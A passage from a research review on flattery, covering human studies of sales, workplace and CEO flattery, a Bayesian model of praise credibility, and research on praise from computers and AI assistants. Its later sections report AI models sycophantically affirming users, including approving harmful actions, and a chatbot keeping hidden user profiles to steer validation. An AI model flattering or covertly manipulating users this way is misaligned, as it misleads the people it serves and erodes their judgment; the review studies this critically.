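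The first step resembles Chan and Sengupta's implicit attitude, and a five-second limit should prevent correction much as a conversation does. But the findings conflict, because Campbell and Kirmani found that busy people became suspicious when the motive was obvious, whereas hurried readers of the leaflet rated the store well despite its very obvious motive. A strict deadline may interrupt people's thinking earlier than a distracting conversation does. A printed leaflet is also easier to ignore than a salesperson standing in front of you.

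Using persuasion knowledge does not always make people more sceptical. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which using it made people find a message more credible. This fits Friestad and Wright's model, which includes beliefs about whether a tactic is appropriate as well as whether it is effective. A shopper who knows how sales pitches usually go is also well placed to recognise a fair one. Flattery is less likely than a money-back guarantee to gain credibility this way, but most people don't resent a waiter's politeness just because they know it is part of the job.

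### Suspicion after the sale

The marketing researchers Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke tested whether shoppers distrust a compliment even after a sale, when the clerk has less obvious reason to flatter them. *Christmas Clerks Beware* (2006), an article by Lorraine Chan from the University of British Columbia, describes the study, which took place at a sunglasses kiosk in the university's student union. Clerks told some of the 102 students before they bought, and others afterwards, that the sunglasses were great and really suited them. They chatted with the rest but paid no compliments. Every student then filled in a questionnaire about how trustworthy the clerk was.

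In *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007), Main, Dahl and Darke report that students distrusted clerks who flattered them, even when the compliment came after the students had paid and no longer served any obvious sales motive. They call this a sinister attribution error, meaning that people see a worse motive than the situation justifies. They argue that people judge salespeople through both deliberate thought and a more automatic response.

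Main had found the same pattern in her doctoral thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2005). In the first study, people imagined being in a shop. They reacted badly to flattery before a purchase, as they had reason to, but their reaction to flattery after the purchase was also more negative than the situation warranted. In a field experiment, real shoppers took even less notice of the timing and responded simply to whether they had been flattered. In another, the flattery came after a negative comment, much as Jones advised flatterers to admit a weakness first, and shoppers responded only slightly better.

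Chan and Sengupta found a favourable automatic reaction to flattery, and Main and her colleagues found an unfavourable one, but they use "automatic" differently. Chan and Sengupta mean that people answered within five seconds. Main and her colleagues mean that the students' suspicion at the kiosk didn't depend on whether the clerk had anything to gain. The students answered a questionnaire after the purchase, with no reported time limit, so their distrust may correspond to the leaflet ratings that people had time to consider, which were less favourable than the quick ones. The questionnaire also asked whether the clerk had flattered them and when. If that question came first, it may have prompted some of the suspicion.

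The kiosk study provides little evidence about sales. The students filled in the questionnaire after buying a pair of sunglasses, so it could measure only what they thought of the clerk. Lorraine Chan's article nevertheless opens with the claim that compliments do little to clinch a sale. In their review of earlier research, Cavazza and Guidetti cite several studies in which customers were more likely to trust salespeople who complimented them, and to go along with what they asked.

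### People who are pleasant only to their superiors

Observers may also see how a flatterer treats people who have nothing to offer him. *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) reports five experiments on how people judge someone who is likeable towards superiors. In the first two, participants found a person who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates extremely dislikeable and "slimy".

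Vonk's third experiment suggests that pleasant behaviour towards a superior made participants suspect an ulterior motive, and that unpleasant behaviour towards a subordinate confirmed their suspicion. Participants then seem to have taken the pleasant behaviour as evidence of calculation, rather than as a good quality that partly made up for the unpleasant behaviour.

In the fourth experiment, participants expected this pattern enough to mistakenly believe that the person had been more likeable towards superiors. In the fifth, participants noticed the pattern of "licking upward-kicking downward" unprompted, regardless of how much time they had to process the information. Campbell and Kirmani would expect this even if suspicion generally takes effort, since the motive is obvious and almost everyone knows why an employee might be charming to the boss and curt with the trainee.

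Suspicion of insincerity is milder when no rudeness confirms it. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999), 129 people rated 20 behaviours directed at either superiors or subordinates. They rated likeable behaviour favourably in both cases, but less so when it was directed at superiors.

### Who judges, when, and how obvious the motive is

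Vonk's participants were observers and received no compliments themselves. A superior enjoys the praise, and may also never see how the employee speaks to a trainee, which is the evidence that confirms the suspicion of insincerity. A flatterer can therefore have a terrible reputation among his colleagues and a good one with his boss.

Quick reactions to flattery can be hostile, and thinking can soften them. In Chan and Sengupta's later research, envious onlookers were hostile in their quick reactions and kinder in their considered ones. The leaflet had the opposite effect, although its flattery was plainly insincere. People's first reaction seems to depend on whether the praise makes them feel better or worse about themselves, and thinking can then make their judgment more or less favourable.

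Suspicion may be strongest right after the flattery. Main and her colleagues questioned buyers soon after they paid, and Chan and Sengupta's students also gave the flattering store little advantage at that stage. Main's buyers might have thought better of the kiosk three days later. But distrust can last. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007), a university news article, describes research by Darke and Robin Ritchie in which people who had seen a deceptive advertisement remained more sceptical 24 hours later, and were sceptical of other companies' advertisements as well as the deceiver's. Doubts about a compliment may fade more easily because a store's claim that you have good taste is much harder to disprove than the claim in a deceptive advertisement.

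The flatterer's job, as well as the timing of the compliment, affects how obvious the motive is. Campbell and Kirmani could make the motive less obvious by moving the compliment to after the sale, but this didn't help the clerks at the kiosk. Shoppers may distrust salespeople so much by default that timing makes little difference. Lorraine Chan cites a 2003 Ipsos-Reid survey in which only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 9% for national politicians and 33% for auto mechanics. The same compliment from someone with nothing to sell would probably raise less suspicion. In earlier studies by Cavazza, a politician who briefly praised his opponent seemed more trustworthy, though not more competent. Voters expect politicians to attack their rivals, so they had less reason to think the praise was self-serving.

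People can also distrust a flatterer and still give him what he wants. Main and her colleagues asked about trust, while the coupon experiment measured a choice. A student who thinks a store's compliments are nonsense can pick its coupon without changing her mind, and the store couldn't tell from her choice that she had doubted it.

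## What does repeated flattery do to liking and trust between people?

The shop leaflet and the student candidate each flattered their audience once, but the claim that people enjoy flattery at first and then lose trust in the flatterer is about repeated compliments from the same person. The claim sounds plausible, but the classic experiment behind it measured only liking, and "trust" also covers credibility.

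### Gain-loss theory

In 1965 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder asked whether we are more attracted to people who grow to like us than to people who have liked us from the beginning (Finkel and Baumeister, *Attraction and Rejection*, 2010). Eighty women at the University of Minnesota each had seven short meetings with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers. After each meeting, the participant overheard the other student tell the experimenter her opinion of the participant. At the end, participants rated how much they liked the other student from −10 to +10.

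| What the participant overheard | Average liking |
|---|---|
| Criticism at first, then praise | 7.67 |
| Praise throughout | 6.42 |
| Criticism throughout | 2.52 |
| Praise at first, then criticism | 0.87 |

Under Aronson's gain-loss theory, a rise or fall in someone's regard for us affects us more than constant regard does. He concluded that a stranger's compliment can please a wife more than the same compliment from a husband who has always admired her.

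One explanation is relief, because praise feels better when you have just been worrying about criticism. Another is that a person who starts out critical seems discerning, so her later praise means more. If discernment is the explanation, the result supports the common claim about flattery, because someone who has only ever praised you has never shown that she can tell good from bad.

The experiment is weak evidence that repeated praise loses its effect, though. Participants who heard only praise still liked the other student a great deal, though a little less than participants she had criticized at first and later praised. Aronson and Linder measured liking only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether it rose or fell over the seven meetings. It also doesn't show whether anyone doubted the praise. The difference in liking between participants who heard steady criticism and those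 who heard praise turn into criticism was too small to rule out chance.

Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. In 1972 Jerome Tognoli and Robert Keisner reran the experiment and did not find that people preferred the late convert. Ellen Berscheid and colleagues reported in 1976 that the preference appeared when participants had only one person's opinion to consider. When participants could compare the late convert with a steady admirer, they liked the steady admirer better. Most people know several others who have opinions about them, so the second situation is probably closer to ordinary life.

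### Praise for everyone

A better argument for the common claim comes from attribution theory, which is about how people explain each other's behaviour. In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that they do this by looking at how the behaviour varies. Suppose a tutor writes "superb" on your essay. You might ask whether she writes it on everybody's essays, whether she writes it on all of yours, and whether other tutors agree with her. If everybody in the class got the same comment and other tutors disagree with her, you learn that she is a generous marker but nothing about your essay.

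On this view, repetition does no harm by itself. A tutor who praises all ten of your essays might be indiscriminate, or you might have written ten good essays. To tell which, you would need to see what she wrote on a bad essay, and your classmates can often find one more easily than you can. Like the observers in Vonk's experiments, they see how the flatterer treats other people.

Many people expect frequent praise to lose its effect. *Adherence to Technology-Mediated Insomnia Treatment* reports interviews with coaches and potential users about a computer-based sleep coach. Both groups thought its compliments could help, but not if they came too often or for trivial achievements. They wanted varied compliments that referred to what the user had done. These were predictions about imagined praise, and people aren't always good at predicting what will motivate them. Most interviewees disliked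 the idea of awarding points, for example, but a few said points had unexpectedly motivated them elsewhere.

### A compliment a day

In *Kind words do not become tired words* (2020), the psychologists Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley tested whether praise loses its effect when repeated over several days. They first asked people to predict how someone would react to a series of compliments. People expected each compliment to feel less positive and less sincere than the one before.

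Epley et al. (2023), a review of research on kindness, describes a study in which people received a new compliment on each of five days in a row. The people giving the compliments underestimated how good the recipients would feel. According to EHSCareers' *Compliments boost morale. So why do we hold back?*, the compliments improved recipients' mood by a similar amount each day. This suggests that praise does not quickly lose its effect.

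People make the same mistake when they give compliments on a single occasion. In another experiment, Zhao and Epley separated couples visiting a tourist attraction in Chicago and had one partner write three sincere compliments for the other. The couples had known each other for ten years on average, but the writers still underestimated how pleased and overestimated how awkward their partners would feel.

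Epley and colleagues think this happens because the person giving a compliment worries about competence, such as whether the words are right, while the person receiving it mostly notices the warmth. This would help explain why the compliments didn't lose their effect with repetition. "You were so patient with my mother" on Thursday is still a friendly act, even if you heard something equally nice on Wednesday.

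It is less clear that the result applies to flattery. Zhao and Epley studied kindness, and their recipients presumably had little reason to suspect the people who praised them. Each compliment was also new, whereas an insincere colleague who says "brilliant as always" after every meeting repeats the same one and gives people reason to doubt it. Mood is closer to liking than to credibility, because a compliment can cheer people up even if they don't think it accurate, as Swann's participants with low self-esteem showed. The experiment is good evidence that people don't tire of praise within a week, but it doesn't show whether they go on believing it.

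### What flattery did to chief executives

Chief executives (CEOs) of large companies hear flattery for years from people with obvious reasons to offer it. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed 451 CEOs of American companies and 3,135 managers and directors who dealt with them. The managers and directors reported that, in the previous twelve months, they had complimented the CEO's insight on a strategic issue "in a way that slightly exaggerates" it an average of 3.64 times, and had expressed agreement they didn't fully feel an average of 3.31 times.

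That is only about one exaggerated compliment every three or four months from each person, but a CEO deals with many people. The CEOs noticed the compliments, since their counts closely matched those of the people who gave them.

Park and colleagues measured overconfidence as the gap between CEOs' ratings of their own strategic judgment and leadership and the average rating their colleagues gave them. CEOs who received more flattery overrated themselves more. This was also true among the 313 CEOs for whom the researchers could control for the previous year's overconfidence, so it is less likely that the pattern arises only because vain CEOs attract flatterers.

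The overconfidence mattered most when the company was doing worse than its competitors. Over the next two years, the more overconfident CEOs were less likely to change strategy. The researchers measured this through shifts in the range of products and in spending on areas such as research and advertising. These CEOs' companies went on to do worse, which makes boards more likely to dismiss a CEO. In companies with poor results, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64%, according to the researchers' model.

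Flattery from outsiders seems to have mattered less. Favourable press coverage also appeared to make CEOs stick to a failing strategy, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for flattery from other managers and directors. They suggest that CEOs respect their peers' judgment more than journalists'.

The flattery was poor evidence of what colleagues really thought, because its amount had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how highly the same colleagues rated the CEO in the survey. The flattered CEOs also received no less bad news than other CEOs, so they apparently had the information they needed but gave it too little weight.

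Park and colleagues explain this partly by how people respond to repeated claims. Someone who hears the same claim from several people takes their agreement as a reason to believe it, especially if the claim is flattering. Kelley also treats agreement among judges as a sign that they are responding to something real. This inference works well for tutors who mark independently. But the directors who praise a powerful CEO may all want the same thing from her, such as a recommendation for a seat on another board, in which case ten compliments are little better evidence than one.

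So repeated flattery made things worse for these CEOs, but not by turning them against their flatterers. Park and colleagues didn't measure how much the CEOs trusted the people who praised them, and they averaged the flattery over many colleagues, so their data can't show whether a particular relationship soured. But other surveys they review found that managers and directors who flattered a CEO more were more likely to get the CEO's recommendation for a board seat, and people don't usually recommend someone they have stopped liking or taking seriously.

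All of this is survey evidence, so something the researchers didn't measure could explain part of the pattern. They tried hard to account for the obvious candidates, including narcissism, the CEO's power over the board, and a habit of seeking out people of lower status.

The flatterer's feelings can also change. *Study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a survey of 3,895 pairs of CEOs and top managers, in which managers who ingratiated themselves with the CEO could come to resent them and criticise them to journalists. The link was stronger when the CEO was a woman or from a minority and the flatterer was a white man. Perhaps it is humiliating to keep praising someone you don't admire. If so, repeated flattery can damage a relationship from the flatterer's side while the target still enjoys it.

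### Hardly anyone has followed the same two people

Very few studies follow one flatterer and one target over time, and none of the studies above that do so also measures both liking and credibility. Aronson and Linder's seven meetings were part of a single experiment, with one measurement at the end. Zhao and Epley followed recipients for five days, but the praise was probably sincere. Park and colleagues followed CEOs for years but combined the flattery from all of each CEO's colleagues.

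A proper test would give some people a partner who flatters them and others a partner who praises only what deserves it, then ask both groups every week how much they like their partner and how much they believe what the partner says. The three-week experiment of 2026, which used an AI assistant, came closer to this than any study of human flatterers seems to have. The common claim about human flattery therefore rests mostly on everyday experience and on the argument that indiscriminate praise is uninformative. That argument is sound, and a simple probability calculation shows how quickly it should change someone's mind.

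### What praise is worth as information

Suppose Nadia writes short stories, half of them good, and shows each one to a friend. The figures in this example are invented. An honest friend praises 80% of the good stories and 20% of the weak ones, because even honest people sometimes misjudge a story or want to be kind. A flatterer praises 95% of the good stories and 85% of the weak ones.

Bayes' rule says how much one piece of praise should tell her:

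P(good | praise) = P(praise | good) × P(good) / P(praise)

The bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that a story is good given that the friend has praised it. Of 200 stories, 100 good and 100 weak, the honest friend praises 80 good ones and 20 weak ones, so a story he praises has an 80% chance of being good. The flatterer praises 95 good ones and 85 weak ones, so the chance is 95 in 180, or about 53%. Nadia already knew that half her stories were good, so she learns almost nothing from the flatterer's praise.

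Suppose she starts with a 10% suspicion that her friend is a flatterer, which is odds of 1 to 9. An honest friend would praise half of her stories overall and a flatterer would praise 90%, so each praised story multiplies the odds that he is a flatterer by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After five praised stories in a row, the odds are 1.8⁵/9, or about 2.1 to 1, and her suspicion has risen to 68%.

Nadia's friend has lost credibility because he has praised every story, even though none of his praise was false as far as she knows. When he praised the first story, Nadia should have thought it 75% likely to be good, allowing for her slight suspicion. If he praises a sixth, she should think it only 58% likely to be good.

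This calculation gives Nadia no reason to like him less. She may enjoy his company, be glad that he takes an interest, and find the praise pleasant without relying on it. People do seem to respond to flattery in this way. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received feedback from faces on a screen. They liked the sincere praiser most, then the flatterer, then the face in the control condition, and flattery left them happier than the control did. The more participants tended to seek praise, the smaller the gap between how much they liked the flatterer and the sincere praiser. However, participants also rated flattery as more reliable than the control feedback, so it had kept some credibility.

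In ordinary conversation, people can also like someone whose motive for a compliment is fairly obvious. W. P. Carey School of Business' *The surprising power of giving a compliment back* (2026) describes four experiments by the marketing researchers Xin Zhou, Michelle Daniels and Adriana Samper. Answering a compliment with another compliment generally built more rapport than a simple "thank you", even if people recognised that the reply might be partly strategic. A reply such as "I love your outfit, too" is friendly even though it gives little information about the outfit.

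### Why confident people take longer to notice

Omar also writes stories, has the same friend, and starts with the same 10% suspicion that the friend is a flatterer. But he believes that 90% of his stories are good, so he expects even an honest friend to praise 74% of them, against 94% for a flatterer. Each piece of praise therefore multiplies his odds that the friend is a flatterer by only 1.27.

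| Praised stories in a row | Nadia's suspicion (half her work is good) | Omar's suspicion (90% of his work is good) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 17% | 12% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 5 | 68% | 27% |
| 10 | 98% | 55% |

After five pieces of praise, Nadia should think her friend is probably a flatterer, while Omar should think the friend is probably honest. Omar isn't reasoning badly, and he needn't be vain to accept the praise, any more than the architect who believes her building was good. If he is wrong about his stories, however, his mistake makes a flatterer seem honest.

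The model also treats people's opinions of their own work as fixed, but praise can change them. Suppose a third writer, Lena, thinks she is equally likely to be like Nadia or like Omar. After five pieces of praise, she should be about 37% sure that her friend is a flatterer, but also about 76% sure that 90% of her stories are good. Praise that could have exposed her friend has partly raised her opinion of her own work instead, which makes the next compliment less suspicious. Something similar may have happened to the flattered CEOs.

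A flatterer can slow the growth of suspicion further by adding a little criticism. A flatterer would criticise only 10% of Nadia's stories and an honest friend half, so one criticism after the five compliments lowers her suspicion from 68% to about 30%. This gives a rational basis for Jones's advice to admit a weakness first, and it is similar to the idea that the late convert in Aronson and Linder's experiment seemed more discerning. A total absence of criticism is also stronger evidence of flattery than any particular compliment.

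### Why outcomes expose a flatterer faster

Suppose Nadia and Omar no longer have to rely on the friend's word and can find out how good a story really was, perhaps because several editors independently explain what is wrong with it. A flatterer praises 85% of weak stories and an honest friend praises 20%, so each praised story that turns out to be weak multiplies the odds that the friend is a flatterer by 4.25. One such story raises their suspicion from 10% to 32%, and two raise it to 67%. For Nadia, two such stories are therefore about as strong evidence of flattery as five compliments whose accuracy she never checks.

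The effect is the same for Omar. His high opinion of his work delayed his suspicion because he expected to deserve praise often, but that expectation no longer matters once he knows a story was weak. Praise for a story that turns out to be good helps much less, multiplying the odds by only 1.19, because a flatterer and an honest friend both praise good work most of the time.

The outcome has to be clear, though, and the person has to accept that it reflects the quality of their own work. Park and colleagues argue, without testing it, that flattery should inflate self-confidence most when people lack clear, objective information about their performance. A company's results are a noisy measure of its CEO's quality because they also depend on competitors and the economy. The flattered CEOs could see that their companies were falling behind, but if they blamed the market or the managers who had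 carried out the strategy, the compliments would still have seemed accurate.

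## Do people respond to praise from a machine as they do to praise from a person?

Nadia could make the same calculation about a program that praised every story, because the result depends only on how often the praise is right. But she might enjoy a program's praise less than a friend's, or be slower to suspect it. Researchers began to test this in the 1990s, using computers that could do little more than display a sentence of praise.

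### The guessing game

Fogg and Nass ran the best-known experiment (*Silicon sycophants*, 1997), in which 41 students played a guessing game with a computer. Chiasson's master's thesis, *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (2004), describes the procedure. In each of twelve rounds, the student thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed, usually wrongly. It then asked the student to suggest a question that would help it identify the animal next time.

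After each suggestion, some students got only an invitation to start the next round, while the others got praise. The researchers had told some of the praised students that the feedback came from comparing them with hundreds of other players, so the praise seemed earned. They had told the other praised students that the feedback was random and unrelated to what they typed. At the end, all the students rated on ten-point scales how well various adjectives described their feelings, the game and the computer.

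Students who knew the praise was random still felt better, thought they had played better and had a higher opinion of the computer than students who got no praise. They were also more willing to keep working with it. Their answers were much like those of students who thought they had earned the praise.

Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person. But nobody in their experiment received flattery from a person, so the comparison is with earlier research. The groups were also small, with about 14 students each. An experiment of that size reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more, and one standard deviation is more than three times the average effect of praise in Gordon's meta-analysis. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. This experiment could also easily have missed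 a moderate difference between earned and random praise.

The students might have forgotten that the praise was random, but Chiasson's account of another version of the game makes this less likely. In that version, the computer criticised some players. Those who knew the comments were random dismissed the criticism, while those who thought it was earned felt worse about themselves and about the computer. So players used their knowledge that the comments were random to dismiss criticism but not praise, much as Vonk's account of self-serving interpretation would predict.

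### Computers as social actors

Reeves and Nass (1996) argue in *The Media Equation* that adults respond to computers and television much as they respond to real people and places, even though they know the difference. Many young children do not, and say that popcorn shown on a television screen will spill out if the set is turned upside down. The part of the theory about computers, called "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA), holds that people apply social habits, such as politeness, to computers without believing that computers are people.

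Their explanation is that for most of human history, anything that talked or paid compliments was a person, so people evolved to react socially to these cues automatically. They can suppress the reaction if they stop to think, but nobody can keep that up for long. Campbell and Kirmani describe something similar when busy customers form a good impression of a salesperson and don't stop to correct it. The explanation is hard to test. Fogg's later book *Persuasive Technology* calls automatic reactions the most likely explanation but says that no studies had shown exactly how computers trigger social responses.

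People also seem to return a computer's favours. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that users helped a computer that had helped them more than they helped a different computer. They also worked longer and did better work. This is relevant to flattery because one explanation for why it works is that people tend to like those who seem to like them.

Critics objected that only people who don't understand computers would behave like this, but the participants used computers regularly. Other critics, including the philosopher John Searle, suggested that people were really responding to the programmer. According to Chiasson, participants said they had not thought about the programmer. They also treated two computers as separate individuals even when they believed the same person had programmed both.

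### Experience, voice and age

Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles found in 2004 that only highly experienced computer users responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to flattery from each other, according to the summary in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005). These users tended to believe that the computer spoke the truth, felt better after the praise and judged the computer's performance more favourably. In an informal survey, most people expected experienced users to be less likely to treat a computer like a person.

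If this holds for AI assistants, heavy users are no less susceptible to flattery than beginners. But experience doesn't always make people judge computers more favorably. In Johnson and Gardner's experiment with 60 students, experienced users who had a computer as a teammate rated its information lower than those who had only human teammates. The researchers suggest that the first group treated the computer as a disappointing member of the team, which is still a social reaction.

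In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (Lee, 2008), people played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Some got only factual feedback and others also got praise. Flattery improved people's impressions of the computer and their ratings of its performance, but only among women, and only when the computer communicated through text and a cartoon character rather than synthetic speech. Flattery also made participants more suspicious that the feedback was wrong and less likely to follow the computer's suggestions.

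Lee's participants liked the computer more but found it less credible, which a single question about "trust" would have missed. The drop in credibility conflicts with the finding that experienced users believed a flattering computer. The warning that the computer could be wrong may explain the difference, because it gave Lee's participants a reason to check. Assistants such as ChatGPT carry a similar warning, but it is in small print that regular users probably stop noticing.

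Lee suspected that synthetic speech had suppressed the social reaction, but *The more humanlike, the better?* (2010) reports another trivia experiment in which recorded human speech did not strengthen the effects of flattery. Today's assistants can speak far more naturally than the computers in either study, but that may not make their compliments more effective.

Studies of children have also disagreed. In *Social Presence and Children* (2004), Chiasson reports that other studies found praised children liked the computer more, felt more capable and remembered more of the story they had been reading. In her own experiments, 42 children aged eight to ten received either praise or neutral feedback from a computer. She found little sign of these effects because the children reacted positively either way. If children already enjoy using a computer, a questionnaire can barely measure any extra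 pleasure from a compliment. Her result therefore doesn't show that praise from a machine has no effect on children, especially when a fluent assistant praises something they have made.

### The politeness effect that disappeared

People usually rate someone more kindly when that person is the one asking. In 1994, Nass and his colleagues reported that people showed computers the same politeness. A computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students who then evaluated it on the same machine gave it an average rating of 5.6, while those who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. There were only ten students in each group.

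Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants, following the original scripts closely. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. A sample this size could miss a small effect but would very probably have detected one as large as the original.

Heyselaar suggests that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new. In the early 1990s, even regular users mostly used computers to write documents and email, and a computer that commented on their performance was a novelty. She points to research on robot tutors, which taught children better than traditional methods at first but lost much of this advantage after three weeks.

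There are possible explanations other than novelty. As Heyselaar notes, people today may assume that computers share data, so her participants may have been polite to both machines. That would make the two ratings equal, and both were close to the 5.6 that the original students gave when they were being polite. The original effect may also have been partly luck, given how few students took part. Politeness also differs from enjoying praise, so people might see no need to spare a computer's feelings and still be pleased when it compliments them.

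*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. An assistant can refer back to what you said earlier and explain what is good about your essay. The praise in the guessing game could not refer to anything in particular, and the researchers had told some students that it was meaningless. An assistant's praise should therefore be more convincing, if people haven't become used to it.

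If novelty explains this advantage, it will shrink as people get used to chatbots. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision of the theory, which predicts instead that regular users of such programs tend to develop separate habits for dealing with them, rather than borrowing the habits they use with people. A regular user might learn to skip the compliment that opens every reply. That user still responds socially but has learned to discount praise from this chatbot.

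Some experimental evidence supports the idea of separate habits. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, found that people in a text conversation behaved differently when they thought they were dealing with a computer program than when they thought it was a person. Aharoni and Fridlund ask whether people also respond differently to praise or blame from a computer, especially when the judge has power over them, as a teacher or supervisor does. The guessing game can't answer this question because it compared a flattering computer only with a plain one, not with a person.

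### What users think the machine wants

Users may not suspect an AI assistant's compliments as they would a human flatterer's, because the assistant has nothing obvious to gain from them. In their review of earlier research, Vennemeyer and colleagues report that users generally don't see praise from AI as strategic.

Research on a different task supports this. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies on enforcing established moral rules, such as checking that a clothing company's suppliers don't use forced labour. Consumers judged an AI system more favourably than a person in this role, which the researchers attribute to a belief that the AI has no ulterior motives. They argue that people can imagine a scheming machine, having seen plenty in films, but also know that a machine has no use for money or status.

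Their results may not extend to praise. The researchers expect people to assume good faith most readily when a rule is clear, and note that consumers tend to resist AI in moral decisions that require judgment. Praising a short story also requires judgment. Still, *Digital Companionship* (2025) cites research in which people attributed benevolence to ChatGPT. Users who think an assistant means well can attribute its compliments to good intentions.

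But the company behind the assistant does stand to gain. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) discusses companies that describe their chatbots with psychological terms such as "understands" or "feels". It argues that exaggerating what a companion chatbot such as Replika can do makes conversations seem more meaningful, which strengthens users' attachment and increases the company's revenue. Flattery could have the same effect.

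An assistant can also follow a deliberate strategy hidden from the user. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a chatbot called Day that kept a detailed psychological profile of each user to guide its conversations. One profile described a user who often played down personal struggles and would "respond well to gentle probing and validation". The researchers revealed these strategies later in the study. Jones advised flatterers to find out what the target was unsure about, and Day's profiles contained much the same information.

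A program can side with the user against its maker. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, by Nass and Yen, describes how Nass redesigned Clippy, the paperclip assistant in Microsoft Office that many users hated. When a user said that its advice hadn't helped, the new Clippy claimed to be angry and proposed complaining to Microsoft. Nass took the idea from the way unpopular people make friends by finding a scapegoat. A user who sees the program as an ally may be less likely to ask what its maker wants.

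When the company's interest is obvious, flattery has mixed effects. Sun, Liao and Yang (2026), in *When Flattery Backfires*, gave 167 people product recommendations from a brand's AI agent. More flattery made the agent seem warmer but less authentic, and both impressions affected people's opinion of the brand and their intention to buy. It made no difference whether the brand was luxury or mass-market. Users of a shopping assistant know it is there to sell, as customers know a salesperson is, but they still found the agent warmer when it flattered them more.

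A direct test with a general assistant would remind some users that the company profits from their continued use just before the assistant praised them. The closest early experiment is one Chiasson describes, in which Reeves and Nass asked some participants to think about the programmers while a computer taught and evaluated them. These participants found the computer less friendly and less effective than those asked to think about the computer did. The programmers had no obvious ulterior motive, so a reminder of a company's profit motive might lower opinions further.

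### What an AI label changes

Knowing that a message came from AI can also make it less welcome, even if nobody suspects a motive. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak compared AI and human replies to people describing their situations. They also varied whether recipients believed a reply came from AI or a person. The AI replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI.

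One reason may be that people are less sure that an AI means what it says. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read short dialogues containing ironic or literal replies, which the researchers said came from either a human or an AI companion. Readers who thought the AI had no intentions should have taken its ironic replies for misunderstandings. The researchers measured brain activity and how readers classified the replies, and concluded that readers only partly attribute intentions to AI.

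If there is no intention behind an assistant's compliment, it could have less effect and also arouse less suspicion, because the user has no liking to return and no scheme to worry about. The other explanations for why flattery works depend less on intention, as the success of the department store's leaflet suggests. Agreement from an assistant can also reassure people that they are right, as long as they think the assistant is well informed.

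The label experiment applies better to an email that a colleague may have written with AI than to a conversation with ChatGPT. A recipient who learns that AI wrote the email finds out that the colleague put in less effort than it seemed. Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that a program is answering, so its praise can't disappoint them in that way.

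## How do people judge a flattering assistant after one conversation?

People can respond to an assistant's flattery even when they know it is a program. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an AI wrote all the advice, but some participants thought a person had written it. Participants thought less of the advice when they believed it came from an AI, but flattering advice raised their opinion of their own conduct about equally in both cases.

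Single-conversation experiments measure what people think of an assistant within minutes of using it. Most have found that people like and trust a flattering assistant at least as much as a franker one, but some have found that flattery lowers trust. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what people talked about, how obvious the flattery was, whether people could check the assistant's answers, and whether the comparison assistant was neutral or critical.

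### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first counted how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, approve of what users say they have done or plan to do. They call this social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. An assistant can do this while contradicting the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who says they think they did something wrong.

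The researchers gave the models 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum called r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On the Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the readers had blamed the writer. Another language model then judged whether each reply clearly approved or disapproved of the user's action, and the researchers calculated an endorsement rate:

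endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

The models sided with the writers of the Reddit posts 51% of the time and approved of the harmful actions 47% of the time. On the requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. Across the whole study, the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans".

The models probably approved of about 87% of the actions in the requests for advice, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view, which would put the approval rate at about 58%. Treating the labels as ratios would also make no sense for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero.

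The human rate there is zero only because the researchers picked posts where readers had blamed the writer. Reddit voters may also be harsher than most people, although the result held up when paid online workers were the judges.

The rates also leave out every reply that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. It therefore explicitly approved of roughly one harmful action in ten, which is still worrying but much lower than 47%. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reports that the overall finding holds when implicit approval is also counted.

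### Advice about a quarrel

The researchers then tested how this approval affects people. In two experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, each person imagined being the writer in one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit posts. They read a reply that either took their side or, as Reddit's readers had, told them they were in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and answered questions on seven-point scales.

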